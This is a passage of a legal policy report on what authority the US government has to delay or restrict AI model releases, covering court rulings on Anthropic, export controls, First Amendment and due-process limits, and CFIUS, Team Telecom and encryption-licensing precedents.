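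The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result in September on section 4713 of title 41, which Congress passed in 2018. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority asked what Anthropic does, "not why Anthropic does it", and so did not require any bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was targeting hostile and deceptive acts.

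The wording of the two laws may explain part of the disagreement. Section 3252 names an "adversary" and ends its list of harmful acts with "subvert", while section 4713 ends its list with the more neutral "manipulate".

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by late November, but Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

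Even the majority's broad reading would not support a release review, because the risk has to concern something the government buys. If OpenAI had refused to delay the public release of GPT-5.6, no Pentagon system would have worked any differently. In the dispute over notice, the judges upheld an immediate exclusion on grounds of urgency. A release law with a broad exception for urgent cases could similarly leave a company without the protections Congress wrote for ordinary cases.

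### Purchasing and contract terms

The government can ask for more from a company that wants to sell to it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor, and her ruling left agencies free to end Anthropic's contracts by lawful means. An agency could therefore make early access for testing a condition of buying a model. The contract could set terms for when the 30 days start and what happens if the tests run late, and the developer could enforce them.

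The Pentagon already imposes standard terms on AI companies. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use", the condition Anthropic refused. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defends this kind of bargaining in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the Pentagon and decline its business, but argues that the military must be able to make demands of a vendor its missions depend on.

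Contract terms affect only developers that want to sell to the government, and the contracts themselves may be worth too little to sway the largest ones. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that the government's measures as a whole could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Much of that potential loss presumably came from Hegseth's order that every military contractor stop doing business with Anthropic.

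The government later conceded that no statute supported that order. Its lawyers also said contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The government can therefore lawfully apply much less pressure through its purchasing than Hegseth first did.

### How courts now read broad powers

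For forty years, when a statute was ambiguous, courts generally accepted any reasonable interpretation by the agency that administered it. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still find an agency's view persuasive, and Mark and Scher note that one test is whether the agency has been consistent. Commerce would do badly on that test if it argued that hosted access is an export, because BIS had advised companies otherwise since 2009.

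*Loper Bright* may matter less for export controls than for other rules, because the Court based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act and Congress exempted export controls from that Act's provisions on judicial review. Judges also still trust officials' factual judgments about security. In the Anthropic case, CCIA notes, the D.C. Circuit said the Pentagon was owed "more deference" on such assessments.

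Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over something of great economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let it push the country's electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to a system for approving AI models.

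The tariff ruling of February 2026 makes the future of the major questions doctrine less certain. The U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation does not include tariffs. But only Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the doctrine, and they refused to exempt emergency laws from it. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to reach the same result.

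Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the majority as sharply fractured over the major questions doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) calls the doctrine "more tenuous" after the decision. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that the Court has not settled whether the doctrine strictly requires a clear statement from Congress or is only one of several aids to interpretation.

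Three of the six justices want clear authorization, and the other three rely on ordinary meaning. A domestic release licence based on an old statute would probably fail under either approach, because none of these statutes mentions approving a product for release.

A ban on foreign customers has better prospects. IEEPA expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" exportation. The majority also distinguished tariffs, which raise revenue, from familiar measures such as prohibiting transactions. Roberts left open how the doctrine applies to other foreign affairs powers. The three dissenters would have made an exception for foreign affairs.

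The tariff case also shows how long a company might wait for a ruling. The Court ruled about a year after Trump imposed the first of the disputed tariffs, and a new AI model could be obsolete in that time. The government had collected more than $200 billion before the ruling.

### The argument that a release licence needs a new act

Officials need legal authority to forbid a company from releasing a product. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would immediately block a permit system with no plausible statute behind it.

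The next premise is that no existing statute gives an agency this authority over AI models in general. Mark and Scher point out that agencies can regulate particular uses, such as AI in aircraft or medical devices, but not the release of the underlying model. The premise is convincing for sales to Americans but weaker for sales to foreign customers, because the government has reasonable arguments under both IEEPA and export control law.

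Supporters of a new act argue that courts will not infer such a large power from vague wording. Mark and Scher cite more than $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2024 to show what is at stake, and spending has grown a lot since. After the tariff ruling, the major questions doctrine is a less certain basis for this argument, but ordinary statutory interpretation leads to much the same result.

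Finally, since *Loper Bright*, an agency cannot rely on its own generous reading of an old law to claim this power. If all four premises hold, Congress has to pass a new law. Mark and Scher think the law would have to grant the power explicitly but would not need to spell out every policy. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that only Congress can create and fund an independent body to test models and possibly license them.

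The main counter-argument is that export control law already licenses technology by category. BIS adds categories to its control list without Congress having to name each chip or machine tool that needs a licence. It added model weights in January 2025 and could restore that entry. A licence for foreign access can also work like a licence for the whole launch, as it did in June.

That workaround works only until developers can check users' nationality, and it rests on the disputed claim that hosted access is an export. The argument for a new act therefore still holds, but more narrowly. The government can probably require a licence today before a developer sends unpublished weights abroad, but it would need Congress to require one before a developer offers a model to Americans.

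### Officials who want to keep the leverage

Some officials see the threat of export controls as useful in itself. In October, Emil Michael told The Information that such controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited earlier limits on encryption exports and said the government had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. Michael is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, responsible for its relationship with the developers.

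Michael said Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model. No procedure with notice and a hearing would be that fast. Officials may also fear that published limits would show developers how far they could safely resist.

But Michael's remarks could hurt the government in court. Commerce justified the June letter by citing the risk of foreign military use, while Michael described export controls as a way to deal with companies that do not cooperate. Lin treated officials' public statements as evidence that the Pentagon had wanted to punish Anthropic. A developer that received another export control letter could use Michael's interview to argue that the stated security reason was a pretext.

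The table ranks the available powers by how well each would support holding back an American model, and rates how well each protects the developer.

| Rank | Authority | Legal strength | Procedural protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract terms | Strong, but only for developers that agree to them | High if the contract sets deadlines and remedies |
| 2 | Export control law | Fairly strong for unpublished weights sent abroad, doubtful for hosted access, none for sales to Americans | Low: no advance notice and little court review |
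| 3 | IEEPA | Moderate for foreign customers, very weak for Americans | Low: a declared emergency, but no hearing or deadline for the developer |
| 4 | Defense Production Act | Moderate for compulsory reporting, weak for delaying a release | Low: no procedure designed for release decisions |
| 5 | Supply-chain risk statutes | Very weak: they exclude a supplier from government contracts and do not stop public sales | Medium: written findings and court review, but notice can give way to urgency |
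| 6 | Executive Order 13873 | Almost none for American models, stronger against Chinese suppliers | Medium: notice and a chance to respond |

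## Keeping release decisions within constitutional limits

A new act of Congress would give officials authority to hold back a model, but the Constitution would still limit how they used that authority, as it would under any other statute. The First Amendment restricts the government if releasing a model counts as speech. The Fifth Amendment requires due process, or fair procedure, before the government takes away someone's property. Officials also can't use threats to get informally what the First Amendment bars them from ordering.

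### Source code and weights

The closest precedents on speech come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a controlled export. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and discuss it with other researchers. Officials told him he needed a licence. A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999, by two votes to one. The panel objected that officials had no clear criteria, could take as long as they liked and faced almost no review by a court. All three objections would also apply to the June letter to Anthropic.

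*Bernstein* is weak authority, however, because the full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules before the court could decide. Mark and Scher treat the opinion as persuasive at most. They also read it as denying protection to object code, but the panel seems to have left that question open.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, another appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly expressive but still upheld an order against posting it.

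These cases apply well to the code that engineers write to train and run a model, but poorly to weights, which nobody writes or can read. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, describes weights as mainly instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies the Supreme Court's usual test for expressive conduct. Weights fail both parts of that test, which asks whether someone meant to convey a particular message and whether the audience would probably understand it.

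Paradis, writing in Lawfare in 2024, argued instead that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" themselves, although he called the point contestable.

The sceptics have the better argument about weights themselves, but their case is weaker when a developer publishes weights so that other researchers can study them, much as Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models.

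### Outputs and hosted access

Most of the argument about weights concerns open models, which the August framework exempts. The June order and the GPT-5.6 request both concerned hosted models, so people lost access to the models' answers.

Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an AI model's answers are protected for two reasons. The first is that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on this right to strike down a law that made people ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before they could receive it. The second is that a developer makes editorial choices when it selects training data and designs guardrails, much as a newspaper does when it selects articles.

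Salib disagrees. He sees no protected speaker behind a model's answer, because developers build these systems to produce almost anything, including claims that neither the developer nor the user has ever thought of. He thinks the First Amendment still applies, though less strictly, when the government regulates listening or tools for speech, such as loudspeakers. Mark and Scher take a position between the two. They expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to produce, but not to recognise the model itself as a speaker.

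The disagreement matters because its outcome determines how strong a justification the government must give a court. Under strict scrutiny, officials must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. Under intermediate scrutiny, they need an important aim unrelated to suppressing expression, and can't restrict speech much more than that aim requires. An order holding back a model that can hack into power stations would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, but it could fail strict scrutiny if a better classifier would have removed the danger.

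Lawfare's article, written to defend a California safety bill, predicts that courts would apply intermediate scrutiny at most. It compares safety rules to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. But it says a regulator might well lose in court if it rejected every safety certificate unread or deliberately set standards that nobody could meet. If the threshold were secret, both the developer and officials would struggle to show whether this had happened.

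The Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025 also favours the government. The Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to American app stores. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted Congress's concern about Chinese access to users' data. The Nation (2025) called the ruling very good news for the regulation of AI. But Congress had passed that law after long study and given the company 270 days to comply. The decision therefore supports a release statute more strongly than it supports a letter that takes effect the same evening.

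A ban limited to foreigners is further complicated because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. A British user in Leeds therefore could not have brought a First Amendment claim over Fable 5, but Anthropic or a Canadian engineer living in Seattle could have.

| What officials restrict | Likely protection | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
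| Source code and research papers | Strong, though less so for code that does something dangerous | People write and read them to exchange ideas |
| Published weights | Unsettled, probably weak | They instruct a machine, but researchers also share them for study |
| Particular answers, because of the views in them | Strong | Users have a right to receive ideas, and developers make editorial choices |
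| Hosted access, because of hacking ability | Unsettled, probably intermediate scrutiny | The model is a tool for speech, and officials are concerned with what it can do |

The constitutional risk depends heavily on what reviewers ask a developer to change. Asking Anthropic to block a hacking technique is fairly safe, but asking it to rewrite the document that sets out a model's values would be much riskier. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of such documents raises First Amendment problems.

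### Prior restraint and the *Freedman* safeguards

A prior restraint is a government bar on speech before it is published. American courts presume such bars unconstitutional, and national security alone does not justify one. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds. A "classic" prior restraint forbids particular speech, and to justify one the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. An order forbidding Anthropic's researchers to publish a paper on how they trained Fable 5 would face this test. An "administrative" prior restraint is a licensing system, which courts can accept if it has the right procedures. Mark and Scher put a system for approving model releases in this category and think courts would probably allow it.

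The standard list of procedures comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the system gave exhibitors too little protection. If the board rejected a film, the exhibitor had to take the board to court, and judges had no deadline for deciding. In the one reported appeal, the first ruling had taken four months and the final one six.

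The Court required the censor either to issue a licence or to go to court within a short, fixed period. The censor, not the exhibitor, had to prove that the film was unprotected. Any restraint before the judge ruled could only preserve the status quo, and the ruling had to come promptly. The justices pointed to a New York procedure for books as a possible model. It provided a hearing within a day and a decision within two days after that.

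A release review could adopt the short deadline in full. Executive Order 14409 applies one to only part of its process and sets no time limit on the partner stage.

Requiring the government to go to court is more demanding, but it could work for orders that officials want to keep in place. If a statute had let Commerce restrict a model on its own authority for only seven days, Commerce would have had to take its case against Fable 5 to a judge by 19 June or let the model return. That deadline was 11 days before Commerce lifted the controls. Under present law, a company has to sue to challenge an order, and only a customer sued over the June order.

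A prompt decision by a judge is the hardest safeguard to transfer from films to AI models. A judge can watch a film in two hours, while skilled testers may need weeks to examine a frontier model. Congress could order courts to hear these cases quickly and have judges decide only whether officials had real evidence and applied the published criteria. A judge can decide that without testing the model again.

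The government would argue that it doesn't need all of this. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city need not go to court each time it refuses a permit for a park event, because the permit rules had nothing to do with what people would say there. The city still needed clear standards and effective court review for applicants. Officials would say that a model's hacking ability is likewise separate from any message. A developer could reply that testers measure that ability by reading what the model writes. Even if the government won this argument, a compulsory version of the present framework would have trouble meeting the remaining requirements, because its threshold is classified and the executive order gives developers no rights they can enforce in court.

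### What *Ralls* requires in a national security case

Due process doesn't depend on whether a model is speech. The best precedent involves Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners that bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near restricted military airspace in 2012. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, recommended that President Obama block the deal, and he ordered Ralls to sell.

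Ralls sued, and in 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the president had taken its property without due process. The judges held that, even when national security is at stake, the government must at least tell a company about the official action, show it the unclassified evidence behind the action and give it a chance to rebut that evidence. The government could still withhold classified evidence.

Ralls had already met officials, made a presentation and answered their questions. The court found this "plainly not enough" because the officials had not told the company what worried them, so it could not tailor its answers. The judges weren't sure that more information would have changed the president's mind, but held that this uncertainty didn't matter.

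The government also argued that the statute barred courts from reviewing the president's actions. The judges agreed that they could not second-guess his finding of a security threat, but said they could review the procedure he had used to reach it. A law blocks constitutional claims only if there is clear and convincing evidence that Congress meant it to. This standard should help AI companies, because the export control exemption from ordinary court review does not mention constitutional claims either.

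*Ralls* also strengthens the argument that a court can hear a case after officials withdraw an order. The committee's initial order against Ralls lasted 57 days before the president replaced it. The court still heard the challenge to that order because such orders are always too short for full review and Ralls planned similar purchases. The judges generally treated anything under two years as too short, which would easily cover the June ban.

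The victory was mainly procedural. According to the law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, a lower court then ordered the committee to hand over its unclassified findings, accept a written rebuttal and send the president an updated recommendation. The order did not require the president to return the wind farms.

### Applying *Ralls* to the June letter

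Lutnick's letter named no specific military use, as Harvard Law Review points out, and no jailbreak, so a company that received only the letter could not have answered it. Anthropic, for example, might have explained how it screens Russian customers when officials wanted it to fix a classifier.

Courts decide how much procedure the government owes a company by weighing the company's interest, the chance that more procedure would prevent a mistake, and the burden it would put on the government. Anthropic's interest was large, and more procedure seems to have had a good chance of catching a mistake. If officials had given the company the evidence first, it could have run its comparison with weaker models before the order rather than after.

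The government has three decent replies. First, the Supreme Court has held since 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Second, the letter formally restricted only foreign access. Third, Ralls owned land rights and companies in Oregon, while Anthropic would have to rely on its existing contracts, which courts do treat as property, and on the American customers it had to cut off.

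Officials could also point out that the phone calls on 12 June gave Anthropic some notice of the jailbreak, but *Ralls* suggests that a conversation can't replace access to the evidence. Anthropic saw Amazon's report at some stage. But if the order rested on the government's own evaluation, as Kessler testified, officials probably owed Anthropic the unclassified parts of that evaluation too.

The government's strongest defence for skipping procedure is urgency, because due process is flexible and officials can sometimes act first and hold a hearing afterwards. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can revoke a pilot's licence immediately if it declares an emergency. An emergency could have excused the lack of procedure on the first night, but by the following week officials had time to write down their reasons.

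A developer that has not yet launched is in a weaker position. In June, OpenAI had plans for GPT-5.6 but no general customers to lose. Mark and Scher advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. A statute could entitle a developer to release its model once the review period ends, which would give the developer something definite to lose.

*Ralls* also leaves a large gap because it does not require officials to disclose classified evidence. The more evidence they classify, the less a company learns. A company that failed the framework's classified benchmark could receive everything *Ralls* requires and still not know which ability had caused the problem, unless the law also required an unclassified summary.

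### When a request becomes coercion

The government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. The Supreme Court first dealt with this kind of pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered harmful to the young, reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions and thanked him in advance for his cooperation. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but after a police officer followed up, the distributor stopped selling the books. The Court held that he had not done so voluntarily.

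The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). According to the NRA's complaint, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance in New York, told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this conduct, if the allegations were true, violated the First Amendment. A plaintiff must show conduct that, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action made to punish or suppress speech. An offer not to pursue violations can be as coercive as a threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the courts' task as distinguishing convincing from coercing.

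Lower courts look at the official's authority, the wording, any mention of consequences and how the recipient reacted. No single factor decides the case. The request to OpenAI came two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and a judge could read it either way:

| Factor | Reading for the developer | Reading for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The commerce secretary, who had signed the Anthropic letter, spoke to OpenAI's chief executive the day before | The two White House offices that made the request had no power to penalise OpenAI |
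| Wording | An official had said that any model at this level would have to go through the government first | It was a request, and the White House later said that no permission was required |
| Consequences | OpenAI had just watched Commerce force a rival's models offline, so nobody needed to spell out a threat | No public account of the talks includes one |
| Reaction | OpenAI held back a finished model and objected to making this the norm | OpenAI called the preview the strongest path to a wide release, which sounds like a business judgement |
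| Purpose | Officials decided who could use a tool for writing and research | Officials wanted to test hacking ability and objected to nobody's opinions |

The developer has a fairly good case that the request carried a threat, and Kessler's remark in July about the "tools" BIS could use strengthens it. The developer has a much weaker case that officials intended to suppress speech. Vullo allegedly wanted to hurt a group because of its advocacy, and the Rhode Island commission wanted certain books off the shelves, but nobody has shown that officials wanted to suppress anything GPT-5.6 might express. If a court decided that hosted access isn't speech, a claim under *Vullo* would fail at the outset.

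Even a successful ruling in such a case may not lead to damages. The Supreme Court ruled only that the NRA's complaint was good enough to proceed, and in 2025 the appeals court dismissed the suit because, when Vullo acted, the law was not clear enough to hold her liable for damages. Customers would find it even harder to win. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users who blamed the government for platforms' decisions to remove posts, partly because the platforms had their own reasons. OpenAI also had its own reasons for its release decision, which could weaken a customer's case in the same way.

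A company can claim retaliation without settling whether a model is speech, because the claim rests on the company's public statements. Judge Lin's August ruling against the Pentagon was based on Anthropic's public criticism of the administration's position in contract talks, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. In its complaint, Anthropic had relied on earlier rulings against President Trump's orders targeting law firms, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Taps Trump-Targeted Law Firm to Fight Blacklisting* reported.

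That reasoning would be hard to apply to the June export order, because nobody has published records comparable to the internal memos and emails that Lin had in the Pentagon case.

### Protections that work under any answer

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. It makes sense to include them for hosted models too. If courts decide that models are speech, a system without these protections could be struck down in its first lawsuit. If courts decide that they aren't, the protections will have slowed the government's decisions a little but still improved them.

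The minimum would be:

- Published criteria that concern what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. They should rule out decisions based on the views a model expresses or on what its developer has said about the government.
- A written notice that names the specific concern, with the unclassified evidence and a usable summary of anything classified. Officials would normally send it before they act. In an emergency they could send it within a few days afterwards.
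- A chance to answer in writing before an official who did not bring the complaint and is not negotiating with the company over something else.
- A fixed end date for every restriction. To keep a model off the market longer, the government would have to persuade a judge, who could read the classified evidence in private.
- A written record of any request to delay or limit a release, stating that the company may refuse and that officials will not hold a refusal against it. They could still act on independent evidence of danger, but they would have to issue a formal order and accept all the other protections.

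## How earlier case-by-case reviews were turned into procedures

The US government has replaced informal security reviews with written procedures several times, including for foreign investment, telecom licences, encryption exports and AI chips. The first three gained timetables, which mostly worked for easy cases. Hard cases often took longer than scheduled, because officials could delay the start of the review period, pause it or let a company start again. The chip rules set technical limits, but officials could still restrict a product that stayed within them.

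### Foreign investment and the CFIUS clock

President Ford created CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, by executive order in 1975. At first it had no clear power to stop a purchase. In 1986 the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, and senior officials objected. Fujitsu withdrew the following year under political pressure, without a legal order. OpenAI later held back GPT-5.6 in a similar way, because officials asked it to.

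Congress responded with the Exon-Florio amendment of 1988, which let the president block a foreign takeover that threatened national security. Officials had 30 days for a first review and 45 for an investigation, and the president then had 15 days to decide. Congress put this power in the Defense Production Act but exempted it from the expiry dates that apply to most of the Act.

Two later disputes led Congress to add detail. In 2006 CFIUS cleared DP World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, to take over operations at several American ports, and the company gave them up after an outcry in Congress. The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 established the committee in statute and required more reporting to Congress. By 2018 members of Congress were worried about Chinese investors buying small stakes in technology companies, which the law did not cover. The Foreign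 Investment Risk Review Modernization Act extended the law to some of those stakes and made some filings compulsory. It also lengthened the first review to 45 days and created a short filing, the declaration, that officials must answer within 30 days.

The percentages below show how the longer review worked. They are calculated from the counts of full filings, called notices, in CFIUS's annual report to Congress for 2025.

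| Year | Notices | Share that went to an investigation | Share withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | 46% | 16% |
| 2017 | 237 | 73% | 31% |
| 2018 | 229 | 69% | 29% |
| 2019 | 231 | 49% | 13% |
| 2020 | 187 | 47% | 16% |
| 2021 | 272 | 48% | 27% |
| 2022 | 286 | 57% | 31% |
| 2023 | 233 | 55% | 24% |
| 2024 | 209 | 56% | 23% |
| 2025 | 207 | 55% | 29% |

The extra 15 days seem to have helped for a while. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of notices that needed an investigation fell by a third, and withdrawals fell by more than half. But Chinese buyers also filed far fewer notices in 2019, so the longer review can't explain the whole improvement. By 2022 withdrawals were back at 31%, probably in part because companies had started to use declarations for simple deals, so the cases still filed as notices were harder on average.

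Companies withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and refiled 51 of them, which restarted the review period. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) calculates that the share of notices withdrawn and refiled rose from 18% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. A refiled case can take another 90 days, for a total of 180, and companies can refile more than once. Sino Pharmaceuticals, a Chinese company, refiled twice before CFIUS cleared its purchase of F-Star Therapeutics in March 2023, according to *How Team Telecom Can Conduct Faster Reviews in No-Risk Cases* (Plotinsky, 2023).

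Formally, the companies ask to withdraw their filing and CFIUS agrees. In most of the 2025 cases, CFIUS had already told the companies it saw a security risk, and they wanted time to consider its conditions. The alternative might have been a referral to the president, so the request was not entirely voluntary. But refiling also benefits companies when it saves a deal that officials would otherwise have rejected on day 90.

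Officials usually took all the time they had. For notices filed in 2025, the median case that closed in the first stage took the full 45 days. The median case that went to an investigation took 91 days, one more than the usual limit, because deadlines that fall on a weekend or holiday move to the next working day. The median declaration took the full 30 days. A short deadline therefore seems to have made officials finish simple cases sooner, but companies could not expect an answer much before the deadline.

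These figures exclude days when deadlines were paused. The statute pauses every deadline when Congress fails to fund the agencies involved, and three such lapses affected cases filed in 2025. The first lasted 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November. Together they paused deadlines for more than 120 days, although few cases would have been open for all three. CFIUS cleared 67% of transactions in the first stage, but the first lapse would have added six weeks to the wait for a company that filed in September.

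### How much discretion CFIUS kept

The president rarely uses the power to block a deal. Between 2016 and 2025 CFIUS received 2,263 notices, and presidents issued nine decisions. Officials have much more influence through negotiation. In 2025 they attached conditions, such as limits on who could see certain technology, in 25 cases. Companies abandoned seven other deals because they could not agree with CFIUS on conditions or CFIUS could not find any that would work. In two cases CFIUS imposed temporary conditions during its review, a milder step than a ban.

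Companies that file with CFIUS can gain what lawyers call a safe harbour. Once CFIUS clears a transaction, it normally cannot reopen the case unless the companies gave it false information or seriously broke the agreed conditions. Anthropic had no such protection for Fable 5 in June.

Even when a detailed statute sets how long each step of a review can take, the outcome can depend on who is president. CFIUS reports that in 2025 it agreed on conditions for a deal that a president had prohibited earlier that year. The description fits Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, which President Biden blocked in January and President Trump allowed in June after a new review.

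### Telecom licences and the clock that starts late

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses companies that carry calls and data between the United States and other countries. When an applicant has significant foreign ownership, the FCC asks the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments about security risks. For years these agencies worked as an informal group known as Team Telecom. Steptoe's *The Long-Pending Team Telecom Reform May Have Begun* explains that the group had too few staff and "no real deadlines", and usually asked the FCC to hold an application until the group had finished its review. Team Telecom took almost seven years to recommend that the FCC deny a licence to China Mobile.

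Companies complained about the delays, and the FCC proposed deadlines in 2016, according to an FCC notice (2020). President Trump adopted a version of the idea in Executive Order 13913 of April 2020. In its FAQ, *The Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation*, the Justice Department presented the change as giving applicants "clarity and reliability."

The White House's *Executive Order on Establishing the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation* gives the committee 120 days for a first review and another 90 if ordinary conditions would not remove the risk. But the 120 days begin only when the chair, the attorney general, decides that the applicant has fully answered the committee's questions, and the order sets no deadline for asking them. If the committee wants to refuse a licence or impose unusual conditions, consulting other departments and notifying the president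 can add about two more months. The order also gives applicants no right to enforce it in court.

Four days after Trump signed the order, the law firm HWG (2020) warned that the deadlines "could prove meaningless in practice", because officials could keep asking questions for months or years before the clock started. The warning was partly right. Plotinsky, who helped draft the order and ran the Justice Department office that handles these reviews, wrote in 2023 that a 120-day review often took six to eight months. The group seldom used the extra 90 days, so most of the delay came before the clock started.

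He also gives an innocent explanation, which is that a CFIUS filing already contains most of what officials need, while Team Telecom had to begin almost from nothing when the FCC sent it an application. The FCC tried to fix this and speed up the four-month review by writing standard questions for companies to answer at the outset. *Standard Team Telecom Questions Take Effect, Completing FCC's Modernization Effort* (Reed, Rupy and Conley, 2024) reports that the FCC adopted the questions in October 2021, but they took effect only in August 2024, after a long wait for approval from the White House budget office.

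If the agencies miss the 120-day deadline, an FCC rule requires them to explain why on the public record. This rule puts some pressure on the agencies but does not help an applicant who is still answering preliminary questions. An applicant also does not get its licence automatically when the time runs out. In August 2026 the FCC said it would not act on applications linked to a $2 billion fibre venture between T-Mobile and Oak Hill Capital until Team Telecom had finished, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Team Telecom Probes T-Mobile’s $2B Oak Hill Fiber Deal* (2026).

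There is less evidence about Team Telecom's overall record than about CFIUS's, because the executive order requires an annual report to the president but not to the public. Plotinsky's estimate is some evidence, but it is one practitioner's judgement. He says the formal process was a significant improvement, which seems right for applicants who might otherwise have waited years.

The order also gave officials a clearer route to reopen old decisions. Team Telecom can review an existing licence at any time and recommend that the FCC revoke it, even if it raised no objection before. Oriishi, who studied more than 4,000 licence applications, notes that the FCC began revoking Chinese licences after the 2020 order. A written procedure may also make it easier for a government to use a power that it had rarely used before, which is a concern for people who favour codification as a way to restrain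 officials.

### Encryption, where officials gave up most of the control

In the early 1990s the State Department treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so companies generally needed an individual licence to sell it abroad. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence. From 1992 they made it easier to export some weaker products whose secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many.

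In 1996, President Clinton moved control over most commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that would let the government recover keys. Few customers wanted such systems. Commerce stopped requiring that promise for 56-bit products at the end of 1998, but the 56-bit threshold was already out of date. That July, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had broken a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

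Commerce issued a far broader rule in January 2000. It created an exemption, License Exception ENC, that let companies sell encryption of any key length to most private customers abroad without the usual licence, after a technical review. Sales to foreign governments stayed under tighter control, and sales to embargoed countries remained prohibited.

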